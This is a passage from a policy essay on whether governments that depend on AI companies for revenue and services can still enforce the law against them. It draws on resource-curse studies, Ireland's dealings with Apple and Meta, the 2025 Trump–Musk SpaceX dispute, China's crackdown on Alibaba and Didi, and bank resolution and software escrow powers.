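Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that both sides were partly right. They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and agreed that oil had no clear effect before the 1970s, but found that from about 1980 it strongly reduced the chance of a dictatorship becoming a democracy, even with fixed effects. Countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of it per person, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500. Andersen and Ross also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 countries without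 comparing them with countries that lacked such resources. Many of the 53 had become more democratic, but countries without oil had done so faster.

They explain the timing by pointing out that governments did not receive most of the oil money until the 1970s. Before then, seven Western companies controlled much of the world's oil and kept most of the profits. Nearly all the oil-exporting developing countries then took over foreign companies' assets, and the rest could demand better terms.

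*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10% of GDP after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. After 15 years, the countries' democracy scores had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. There was no such rise before the peak, so a slow change unrelated to oil is a less likely explanation. These countries still remained much less democratic than those that had never produced oil.

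Smith and Waldner doubt that this is a general law. They think the harm is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, some of which might not have survived as separate states without oil, so counting them exaggerates oil's effect. They also point out that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite their oil, and that Latin American producers generally did so after the early 1980s. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* says that poor data have hampered the whole field, even though the theory is about where governments get their money.

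Oil money probably helped some dictators stay in power after the 1970s. The evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. The history also gives little support to the fear that companies are safe from a government that depends on them for income. Governments that depended on oil revenue seized the oil companies, and the political harm came afterward. Citizens lost influence because their rulers controlled the money, which is a different danger from companies controlling the rulers.

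### Norway, Botswana and other exceptions

Norway is the usual example of a country that became rich on oil and stayed democratic. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials and little corruption. It has saved much of the money in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, so ministers cannot simply spend each year's oil income as it arrives.

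Botswana relied even more heavily on its minerals, mainly diamonds. Ross ranked it first for non-fuel mineral exports, at 35% of GDP. Botswana has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, although the same party won every one until 2024, when it lost power during a slump in diamond sales. One election is weak evidence, but the timing fits what Andersen and colleagues found in oil countries whose revenue fell.

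Strong institutions may explain some of these exceptions. Masi et al. (2024) found that income from resources such as oil and minerals weakens a state's ability to collect other taxes, but not where courts, parliaments or similar bodies effectively limit the executive. Guyana, which recently discovered enormous oil deposits, may become another exception. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that the oil boom has not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

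Dictators with similar resource revenue have also treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in places like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI could make revolts easier to detect and suppress, which would remove that reason for generosity.

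Comparisons between countries chosen in this way are weak evidence. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, two of its main examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The same objection applies to any claim that a country can avoid the problem by copying Norway's fund.

### Ireland and its largest taxpayers

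Ireland is the closest case among rich countries, because a few foreign technology and drug companies pay much of its tax. It collected €22.6 billion in corporation tax in 2022, nearly five times as much as in 2014. The Irish tax authority reported that the ten largest payers provided 57% of it. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, which monitors the budget, estimated that three companies provided 43%. Corporation tax was about 27% of all Irish tax revenue, so those three companies paid roughly 12% of the country's tax.

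Ireland is not a rentier state. It still collects more from taxes on personal income than from taxes on companies, and the foreign companies that its investment agency supports employ about 300,000 people there, so the government has plenty of reason to educate its citizens. This makes Ireland a clearer example than an oil state of how a democracy behaves when it needs both its voters and a handful of companies.

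Ireland's conduct towards Apple fits the revenue argument. In 2016 the European Commission found that Irish tax rulings had allowed an Apple subsidiary to pay an effective rate of as little as 0.005% on its European profits. It ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion plus interest. The sum was about as large as Ireland's annual health budget, but the Irish government went to court to overturn the order. A lower EU court ruled for Ireland and Apple in 2020, but the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's order in a final ruling in September 2024.

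Ministers argued that Ireland had given Apple no special treatment and that companies needed to be able to rely on its tax decisions. The lower court's ruling suggests that the legal argument was serious. Refusing the money also made financial sense if collecting it would have driven investors away, since corporation tax brought in €23.8 billion in 2023. Investors did not visibly leave in the months after the final ruling, and receipts rose to about €28 billion in 2024, excluding the Apple money. Ireland may have overestimated the danger, though a few months is too short a time to tell.

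Data protection enforcement resembles the benefit ministry's problem more closely. Under the EU's privacy law, in force since 2018, a company deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission did not fine a large technology company under this law until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. Privacy campaigners and some other European regulators complained that the commission was slow and lenient.

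The fines then became much larger, at first mainly because other countries intervened. The Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Regulators elsewhere objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, required an increase. The final fine, in 2021, was €225 million. In 2023 the board made Ireland fine Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, although the Irish regulator had proposed no fine.

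Dependence on the companies is one explanation for the Irish regulator's early leniency, but the regulator also had a small staff, a new law to interpret and opponents with excellent lawyers. Its later decisions suggest that these difficulties mattered. Ireland depended on foreign companies as much as ever when the regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and other countries' regulators did not object to either decision.

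The European board's other members nevertheless had less to lose than the Irish regulator by punishing Meta, because their countries did not depend on its taxes. They only needed to come from other countries, whereas Rogoff's conservative central banker had to have unusual priorities. A country outside such a union has no obvious equivalent to the board.

None of the fines threatened to close a company. The 2023 decision also ordered Meta to stop the data transfers within about five months, which could have forced it to withdraw services from Europe. Before the deadline, the EU and the United States agreed on a new legal basis for such transfers, and the order never took effect. Ireland's record therefore shows that a dependent state can impose large fines, at least under outside pressure. It provides little evidence of whether such a state would use the harsher penalties that, in Braithwaite's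 view, fines rely on.

### Where AI differs from oil

An AI company can copy its model to a data centre in another country, while an oil company cannot take its oil field with it when it leaves. Once an oil company has drilled its wells, the government can raise taxes or seize the wells, as many governments did in the 1970s. A government that seized an AI company's offices might get buildings and computers but neither the model nor the engineers who understand it. Data centres are hard to move, however, so a government that hosts many of them retains some of the power of an oil state.

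A company can move its profits to another country without moving anything else. Irwin and colleagues explain that technology companies transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Part of the growth in Irish corporation tax came from American companies that had moved such assets to Ireland. If those companies moved the assets elsewhere, Ireland could lose the tax revenue before it lost any jobs.

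AI companies also supply services that the state itself uses, which few oil companies did on a comparable scale. If the benefit ministry's supplier leaves, the state loses the tax revenue and the ministry's model at the same time. The difficulty of replacing the model then adds to the pressure from the lost revenue. But an AI company that leaves a large country may also lose its customers there, whereas an oil exporter usually sells to foreigners. The threat of lost investment that Lindblom described is weaker when the company needs that market.

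The comparison with oil also assumes that AI will be very profitable. Oil brings governments so much money because it often sells for far more than it costs to extract. If several companies offer similar models, competition could push prices close to cost, leaving most of the benefit with the businesses and people who use them. The state would then have many taxpayers. Wages could still fall, so the government might depend less on workers without depending much on any AI company.

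### Taxing AI

Taxes on AI could replace some of the revenue that governments lose when machines take over paid work, and American politicians have begun to propose them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's plan for technology companies to pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure, Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for an AI tax, and a tax on data centres' electricity in Virginia. Senator Bernie Sanders would take payment in company stock, which would give the public part ownership of the companies. Tax laws are also easier to pass than most other rules for AI companies, because the US Senate can often pass them with a simple majority.

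Irwin and colleagues favour a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and produce. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 would pay the government 10 cents. The customer's country would collect the tax, even if the model ran elsewhere and the company booked its profits in a tax haven.

A tax on tokens would change the kind of dependence that matters for enforcement. Ireland taxes profits, so it loses money if a particular company leaves. A country that taxes tokens keeps collecting as long as its people use some AI model. If the government shut down one supplier, most of the revenue would return once customers had switched to another. The government would still depend on the AI industry as a whole.

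The proposal has gaps. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging businesses from investing in AI. An insurance company that replaced its clerks with a model could stop paying taxes on their wages without paying the token tax. The proposal would also rely on cloud computing companies to check how many tokens AI companies sell. Microsoft and Amazon would then be checking companies they partly own, so the tax authority would need its own way to verify the figures.

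Kulveit and colleagues have a more basic objection to relying on taxes. If the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens who no longer earn wages, those citizens come to depend on the state, which in turn depends on the companies, or at least on their industry. Citizens would be better off than if they received nothing, but they would lose the power they had from paying for the government. Irwin and colleagues share this fear of a rentier state and conclude that governments should pass the taxes early, while they still need their citizens. That would secure the money, but a later government could still cut what citizens receive.

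How governments spend the money would affect how willing they are to enforce the law. Faivre and Cen suggest using AI taxes to fund AI regulators, which often lack money and technical staff. If a regulator received its whole budget of $200 million from such a tax and one company paid 40% of it, closing that company could cost the regulator $80 million, at least until customers found another supplier. Parliament could avoid this by putting the tax revenue into the general budget and setting the regulator's funding separately. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may capture the politicians who design the tax, or move their computing abroad.

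A government could also save the money, as Norway does and as Ireland began to do in 2024 with a new fund for part of its corporation tax. The treasury would still lose $600 million over two years if the government closed the benefit ministry's supplier, but no hospital or pension would depend on that money from month to month, so ministers would have less reason to press the regulator for leniency. Saving is easiest when the revenue first appears, before voters rely on what it pays for.

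## The view that the companies depend on the state just as much

The benefit ministry's supplier also needs things that only a government can provide, which the comparison of B and L has so far left out. On the second view, a company that needs the government as much as the government needs it cannot safely break the law, even if closing the company would do great harm, because the government can threaten it with many losses short of closure.

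### What AI companies need from governments

AI companies need land, electricity and permission to build. Leicht thinks that without favourable treatment, lawsuits over data would overwhelm American AI developers, the grid could not supply their data centres, and permits would come too late. The Biden and Trump administrations both worked to reduce these obstacles. Leicht expects progress would slow or move to other countries if that help stopped.

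The companies also need advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the United States requires licences to export the best ones to China and some other countries. Government contracts bring in money and reassure other customers. When a government stops buying from a company, as the American government did with Anthropic in 2026, the company loses both benefits.

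The companies also depend on the state in less obvious ways. An AI model is a very large file of numbers that may cost billions of dollars to produce, and anyone who copies the file can use it. The company relies on trade secret law to stop departing employees from taking the file to a rival, and on the courts to make customers pay. If a foreign intelligence service tries to steal the model or sabotage a data centre, the company needs the state's police and intelligence agencies. It also needs each country's permission to sell there.

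Because the companies have these needs, a government can penalise them with little harm to itself. If it refused to approve the supplier's next data centre, the company could lose billions, but the benefit payments would continue, so L would be close to zero. Braithwaite's complaint about agencies with a single drastic power would not apply to a government that could choose among several such measures.

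However, officials may not be free to refuse a company permits because it broke an unrelated law. In many countries a court would overturn a planning decision if the real reason for it was a breach of privacy law. Parliament could make a clean legal record a condition of new permits, but the privacy regulator would still have to persuade whoever issues them, often a local authority that wants the investment, to refuse one.

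The view is also much more convincing when applied to some governments than to others. The United States hosts the headquarters, staff and many of the data centres of the leading Western AI companies. A small country that only buys their services can do little more than threaten to close its market.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson put the underlying idea into a simple formula. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person or group, since someone who dominates one partner may be subservient to another. A's power over B is equal to B's dependence on A, and the reverse also holds:

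P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

One side depends more on the other the more it wants something the other controls, and less the more easily it can get that thing elsewhere. The ministry depends heavily on its supplier because it must make the payments and nobody else can do the work. The supplier, in turn, depends heavily on the government if it needs a new data centre and has nowhere else to build it.

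Emerson argued that equal dependence does not cancel out power, because each side can still control much of what the other does. Equal dependence between a government and a company therefore does not alone ensure that the law is enforced. The company might, for example, agree to obey privacy law in exchange for lower taxes.

The weaker side can improve its position by wanting less of what the other provides or by finding it elsewhere. The ministry could keep some of its claims staff, for instance, or pay for a second supplier. The balance also shifts if the stronger side comes to want more from the relationship or loses its own alternatives. Emerson linked this loss of alternatives to coalitions. For example, several small countries could agree that a company that breaks the law in one of them will lose its licence in all of them.

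The economist Albert Hirschman applied similar reasoning to trade in his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. He argued that a large country could gain influence by arranging its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partner more than itself. In the late 1930s, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. An AI company that earns 1% of its income in a small country is in much the same position as Germany was.

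Hirschman later criticised the book for stopping there. In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, he argued that the dependent country often gives the relationship far more attention than the dominant country does, and tries harder to escape than the dominant country tries to prevent it. The benefit ministry may likewise work hard to replace a supplier that gives the contract little attention.

In *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye (2012) distinguish two kinds of dependence. "Sensitivity" is the harm that an outside change causes before anyone adjusts to it, and "vulnerability" is the harm that remains after they adjust. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil are equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can switch to domestic energy at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. In the benefit example,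 the loss of $200 million a month measures the government's sensitivity, and the nine months it needs to find a new supplier are the main reason it is vulnerable.

Keohane and Nye add that some countries can reduce their vulnerability by changing the rules. In the late 1960s, Britain and the United States were both sensitive to foreigners selling their currencies, but in August 1971 the United States changed the monetary system, with consequences it considered tolerable. This supports the second view, because a government can change the law under which an AI company operates, while the company can only lobby. But Keohane and Nye warn that such an advantage often produces less influence than expected, because much is lost in bargaining.

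### Hostages and the obsolescing bargain

Mutual dependence can also make promises more believable. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) uses "hostage" to mean something of value that one side puts at risk to support an exchange, and links credible promises to specialised investments that the investor cannot reverse. For example, the supplier might build a data centre that suits only this country's benefit system, while the ministry redesigns its work around the supplier's model. Each would then lose something if the relationship ended.

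A hostage can reduce the temptation to cheat, compensate the injured side and show that the side offering it intends to keep its word. But it fails if the other side would be unwilling to harm it. Seizing the supplier's data centre might stop the benefit payments, so threatening to do so could be no more credible than threatening closure. A cash deposit works better because the regulator could keep the money without interrupting the payments. The deposit would have to be slightly more than $600 million to deter the supplier from misusing the files.

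In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon published a theory of how investments that a company cannot move can shift power to governments over time. He called it the "obsolescing bargain" because the company's original deal with the government becomes obsolete. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain the theory in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Before a foreign company builds a mine, it can choose among several countries, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot take it away. Local people learn how to run it, the profits may look excessive, and the government demands higher taxes or seizes the mine.

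Even in mining, the companies had some ability to protect themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside Chile and abroad. Anaconda, another American company, had no such allies in Chile and received nothing.

The theory is much less accurate outside mining and oil. Eden and colleagues report that manufacturers usually kept their bargaining power, particularly in high technology, because they could keep offering the host country new products and investment. In Mexico, the government was strongest before foreign car makers entered the market. The companies gained power once they had close ties with local suppliers and customers.

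AI companies resemble both the mine and the car factory. A data centre, like a mine, gives the host government some power over the company, though its chips soon become outdated. But a ministry that uses the company's services comes to need it more over time, as the Mexican government did with its car makers. A government should therefore impose any conditions on a supplier before it signs the contract, although it may be able to wait with a data centre.

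### Who can hold out longer

In the earlier comparison of B and L, the government had to replace the company for good. Suppose instead that it suspends the company's licence until the company deletes the model it trained on medical files. The government loses $200 million a month during the suspension and gains B, which is $1 billion, if the company complies. It can therefore continue the suspension for five months before its losses exceed B.

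The company also loses money, say $100 million a month. How long it holds out depends on what deleting the model would cost it (V) and on its reserves (R), the money it can spend before it can no longer pay its lenders:

Government's limit = B / government's monthly loss

Company's limit = the smaller of V and R / company's monthly loss

| Cost of deleting the model (V) | Company's reserves (R) | Company's limit | Government's limit | Who gives way |
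|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $1.5 billion | 3 months | 5 months | The company |
| $2 billion | $400 million | 4 months | 5 months | The company |
| $2 billion | $1.5 billion | 15 months | 5 months | The government |

The best argument for the second view is that if both sides know these limits, the side that would give way first has no reason to start the fight. When the company's limit is three or four months, it complies at once and the payments never stop. Even if it fought for four months, the government would lose only $800 million to gain $1 billion. The threat to suspend the licence is therefore credible, although the threat to replace the company permanently, at a cost of $1.8 billion, is still not.

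The company wins when it has both a valuable model and large reserves. But if the ministry could switch to a second supplier within three months, the government would never lose more than $600 million and would have no reason to give way, however large the company's reserves were.

The calculation assumes that each side sets a limit on its losses at the start and keeps to it. In practice, a side that expects to win within another month may keep fighting long after it has passed its limit, because the money it has already lost is gone either way. The limits are also hard to observe. A company that sells shares has to publish its reserves, but there is no published figure for how many months of missed benefit payments a minister could stay in office through.

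Both sides back down when the dispute matters little to either. Suppose that stopping and restarting the service takes at least a month, and that winning would be worth $50 million to each side. Suspending the licence would cost the government $200 million, and withdrawing the service in protest would cost the company $100 million. Neither threat is credible, because carrying it out would cost more than winning is worth. If both sides have made threats in anger, both have good reason to withdraw them.

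### The quarrel over SpaceX

Something like this happened between President Trump and Elon Musk in June 2025. Musk runs SpaceX, which launches rockets and operates Starlink, a satellite internet network, and Starshield, its military counterpart. SpaceX later merged with Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk had recently left as a senior adviser to Trump, and the two had fallen out in public over a tax and spending bill.

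On 5 June Trump proposed ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would "begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately", as Warren recounted in a letter to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Dragon was the only American spacecraft able to take astronauts to the International Space Station, and NASA had a contract worth about $5 billion for it. *Musk Walks Back Threat to Decommission Dragon Spacecraft* (Grush and Pashankar, 2025) reported that Musk soon dropped the idea.

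Trump's threat lasted longer. The White House told the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion, according to Reuters' *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*. One person familiar with the order said the review was "for political ammunition". Pentagon officials were also considering a smaller role for SpaceX in a planned missile defence system.

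On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, asked agencies for "scorecards" showing the value of each SpaceX contract and whether another company could do the work (*Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut*, 2025). The scorecards were in effect an attempt to estimate L. Officials concluded that they could not eliminate most of the contracts because the Defense Department and NASA needed them, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump, Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program* (2025) had pointed out that SpaceX was due to carry out more than two dozen national security launches over the next few years.

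SpaceX also had a lot of government business to lose. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that American government agencies provided one-fifth of its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, or roughly $310 million a month. That total includes xAI and the social network X. The company warns investors in its prospectus that the government can end contracts without notice, bar it from new ones and revoke its security clearances, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026).

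SpaceX's reserves looked large compared with its government revenue, but small compared with its spending. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* puts its cash at $15.85 billion at the end of March 2026, enough to replace more than four years of lost government revenue. But the company had held $24.75 billion three months earlier, had debts of $29.1 billion and was spending heavily on AI. If its cash had kept falling at that rate, it would have run out in little more than five months without new money. A break with the government could therefore have hurt SpaceX most by frightening its investors.

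The quarrel fits the example in which neither side gains enough to justify a break. It is weaker evidence about law enforcement, because Trump was not trying to punish an offence, and B would be larger for a government with a serious crime to prosecute. The review does show that officials still had to find out who could replace SpaceX after the president had made the threat.

The government's dependence on SpaceX then grew. *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress* (Novelly, 2026) cites a count by the left-leaning Democracy Defenders Fund that SpaceX won at least $10 billion in new contracts after Musk left the government. SpaceX carried out nearly 94% of American orbital launches in 2025. In November 2026, as Democrats in the incoming Congress promised investigations, Musk wrote that he was "happy to cancel" any contract the government did not want. He risks little by making that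 offer while the government has no replacement for SpaceX.

Officials have started to support alternatives to SpaceX. The Pentagon signed a conditional commitment to lend $150 million to its competitor Rocket Lab. But progress is slow, and SpaceX can cause difficulties without making threats. It plans to replace its Falcon 9 rocket with the larger Starship, which many military satellites do not fit. *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026) summarises a Politico report that SpaceX declined to launch three future military missions and that no other company offered to take them.

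### China's campaign against its technology companies

China is the best example of a government that accepted heavy losses to punish its dominant companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech accusing China's financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ma also controlled Ant Group, whose payment app, Alipay, had about a billion users. Ant was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

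The government then turned to the rest of Ma's business. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. Regulators also made Ant restructure its lending business and follow rules similar to those for banks. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators fined the company about $1 billion that July.

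Didi, which dominated ride-hailing in China, raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later, China's internet regulator announced a security review and stopped the company from registering new users. The regulator soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, after its shares had lost more than 80% of their value. The next month, the regulator fined the company 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for breaking data laws and fined its two top executives 1 million yuan each.

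The campaign reached many other companies, and Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion. Part of the fall had other causes, including pandemic lockdowns, a slowing economy and American threats to remove Chinese companies from New York's exchanges. The punishments still seem to have influenced the surviving companies. In 2021 Alibaba and Tencent, the owner of the WeChat app, each pledged 100 billion yuan to social causes that the government favoured.

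This history supports the second view mainly by showing how China's government limited its own losses. It punished the companies severely without closing any of the services that the public most needed. Alipay kept processing payments while Ant's owners lost their share sale. People who already had Didi's app could still order a ride, and its millions of drivers could still work. Tencent's payment service and smaller ride-hailing companies offered substitutes. The companies, by contrast, had most of their customers, staff and data in China and could not realistically leave.

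The government eventually responded to the economic cost. In March 2022, after another steep fall in share prices, Vice-Premier Liu He promised policies to support the markets and called for regulators to finish their work on the large platforms quickly. Didi's app returned to the app stores in January 2023. The state had held out for well over a year, longer than most elected governments probably could.

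China's methods would also be hard to copy in a country with independent courts. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months after the speech, and the government never clearly separated the legal offences from the political one. A state that can punish any company at will can easily make believable threats, but it may struggle to convince companies that obeying the law will keep them safe.

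### Small offences and shared interests

Mutual dependence may prevent a complete break without settling smaller disputes. During the Cold War, the political scientist Glenn Snyder observed that if neither superpower dared to start a nuclear war, each might feel safer starting a smaller one. An indispensable firm could similarly reason that it can repeatedly commit offences worth $50 million if the government will not suspend its licence over one of them.

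The same logic means that small penalties can still be enforced, however. A company that would lose $100 million a month by withdrawing its service will not withdraw it over a fine of $60 million. Small offences go unpunished mainly when the law provides no proportionate penalty or officials are too cautious to impose one.

A supplier can also use the government's dependence to get better terms without breaking the law. *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (Jeans, 2026) describes how American attack drones relied on Starlink in the war that began in February 2026. Within weeks, SpaceX executives told the Pentagon that it was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000. The higher price may have been fair, but the Pentagon had to discuss it when it most needed the connection.

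The balance could also change as AI replaces workers. Each time the ministry replaces an official with the supplier's model, it would take longer to learn to manage without the supplier, so its monthly losses would last longer. The company, meanwhile, needs fewer employees, so it depends less on the state's schools and work visas. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes citizens losing influence in the same way. The government's powers over permits and export licences could weaken if the officials who issue them came to rely on the company's model for that work.

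Companies that replace people with AI need more chips and electricity, so they depend more on whoever approves data centres and power lines. The view that companies depend on the state just as much may therefore remain true of a government that controls those approvals, while becoming less true of one that only buys the service. Large financial reserves would also matter more as AI companies grew richer, because a company could use them to hold out longer than a government that had no second supplier.

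Another danger is that the government and the company cooperate too closely. Keohane and Nye point out that oil companies and oil-exporting governments quarrel over profits but share an interest in high prices, which other people pay. A government and an AI company could similarly agree that the company will provide surveillance or political support while regulators ignore its misuse of medical files. Each would keep to the agreement because it needed the other, and the patients would have no say in it.

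Musk's return to favour gives some reason for this concern. The Pentagon gave him a role in deciding which weapons to build, although SpaceX already held $8 billion in defence contracts (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons To Build*). Shortly before the midterm elections, Trump promised to "protect" Musk from Democratic scrutiny, as Novelly reports. This doesn't prove a corrupt bargain, since SpaceX often wins contracts because its competitors have nothing comparable to offer. But Trump is unlikely to threaten SpaceX with legal action after promising to protect Musk.

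Close cooperation can also make it hard to tell who is responsible. In October 2026 Ukraine suddenly lost part of its access to Starshield, which it used to intercept Russian attacks. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes the decision to Musk, but Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, report that the order came from the White House. Officials and their allies blamed one another, according to PBS News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026).

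The Congress that begins in January 2027 is likely to investigate the Starshield restrictions and SpaceX's contracts. Its Democratic leaders owe Musk nothing, so they have less reason than the White House to keep embarrassing findings secret. But Novelly's sources expect the Pentagon to need years to find enough alternatives to SpaceX, so Congress will still have to pay the company for launches while investigating it.

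## The view that services can continue while owners are removed

A government that depends on a company's services may still be able to remove its owners and managers. The benefit ministry needs the supplier's model, its computers and the engineers who keep both running, but not the chief executive who approved training on medical files or the shareholders who profited. If a state official could replace them over a weekend without interrupting payments, the government could ruin the owners while keeping L small. Its threat to do so would then be credible even without a second supplier.

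Many countries gave themselves such powers over banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and Britain already had them for water and railway companies. No comparable law for AI companies seems to exist yet, so supporters of this view argue mainly from the older laws.

### How the United States would take over a large bank

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act sets out one of the most detailed procedures for removing a company's owners while its services continue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and deals with failed banks, would carry it out. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) describes it as a fallback for financial companies whose ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the country's financial stability.

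The procedure can begin only when a company is in default or in danger of default. A company qualifies if it has filed for bankruptcy or soon will, has losses that are likely to use up nearly all its capital, owes more than it owns, or cannot pay its debts in the normal course of business.

For most companies, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must then recommend the takeover, and the treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. If the company objects, a federal court in Washington has 24 hours to review the decision. It can consider only whether the secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that the firm is a financial company and is in danger of default. Unless the court rules against the government in that time, the FDIC becomes receiver.

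As receiver, the FDIC takes over the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers. It would prefer to start after American markets close on a Friday, so that it has the weekend to set up a bridge company to run the business temporarily. A large American bank usually belongs to a parent company that also owns a brokerage and other subsidiaries. The FDIC plans to put only the parent through resolution. The bridge company receives nearly everything the parent owns, including the subsidiaries, which stay open. The parent's shares and unsecured debts stay with the original parent.

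Suppose the parent's assets have fallen to $70 billion and it owes $80 billion to unsecured lenders. The bridge company starts with $70 billion in assets and none of that debt, so other firms have reason to trust it. If the FDIC later sells it for $70 billion, the lenders lose $10 billion and the shareholders lose everything. Depositors might not notice any change, because their accounts are with a subsidiary.

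The FDIC must dismiss the directors and officers responsible for the failure, and it can reclaim some senior executives' pay. It keeps a list of vetted replacements. It expects to retain most other employees, because they know how the business works.

A takeover could still fail if everyone who dealt with the company cancelled their contracts. Title II stops the other parties to many financial contracts from doing so if the bridge company takes on the obligations within one business day or the FDIC protects them in another way. The largest banks have also added terms to their contracts with important outside suppliers to keep them working. If the bridge company runs short of cash, the FDIC can draw on a Treasury fund for up to 10% of the failed company's total assets. Borrowing more than that, or for longer than 30 days, requires a repayment plan. If the failed company's assets do not cover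 the loans, other financial companies must pay the rest.

The FDIC expects to need nine months or more to restructure the business and return it to private owners. The law allows three years, with two possible one-year extensions.

Much of this depends on work the bank does while it is healthy. Title I of the same Act requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without endangering the financial system. The plans identify the employees, contracts and services the bank could not do without. If a bank leaves serious weaknesses in its plan uncorrected, regulators can restrict its growth or make it sell businesses. The deposit-taking subsidiaries of the eight largest American banking groups submit a full plan every other year, alternating with their parent companies, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

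When the FDIC published its account, no bank of that size had gone through the procedure. Zhang (2026) observes that officials seem to have ignored both living wills and Title II in the bank panic of March 2023. Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, has said that resolution planning failed to deliver practical value (Dodd Frank Update, *Gould calls for shift in Dodd-Frank resolution planning regime*, 2026).

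### Special administration, step-in rights and escrow

Title II would not help against the benefit ministry's supplier even if it covered AI companies, because the supplier can pay its debts. British water law comes closer. Under the Water Industry Act 1991, ministers can ask the High Court to put a water company into special administration if it cannot pay its debts, or if it has broken its main duties or defied an enforcement order so seriously that it should no longer hold its licence. The court appoints an administrator to run the company in place of its directors. Unlike an ordinary administrator, who works mainly for the creditors, a special administrator has a first duty to keep the water running until another company can take over the business.

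A government can also get some control by contract. Step-in rights let a customer run a service itself, or appoint someone else to run it, when the supplier fails or breaks its duties. The ministry's contract could list the misuse of claimants' data as such a breach, without a new law. But the right to run the system is of little use to a ministry that has laid off its claims staff and never employed an AI engineer. The contract would also have to give the ministry passwords, documentation and access to the computers, and the cloud company that owns those computers would have to agree.

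Escrow solves part of that problem. A software supplier deposits a copy of its code with a neutral agent, who hands it to the customer if a specified event occurs, usually the supplier's bankruptcy. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the software that runs the model, the instructions that adapt it to benefit claims and the keys that decrypt all of this. The company would have to renew the deposit with every update, and the ministry would have to test it, perhaps by using the deposited copy to process one weekend's claims each year. Without such tests, the ministry might not discover that something was missing until it needed the system.

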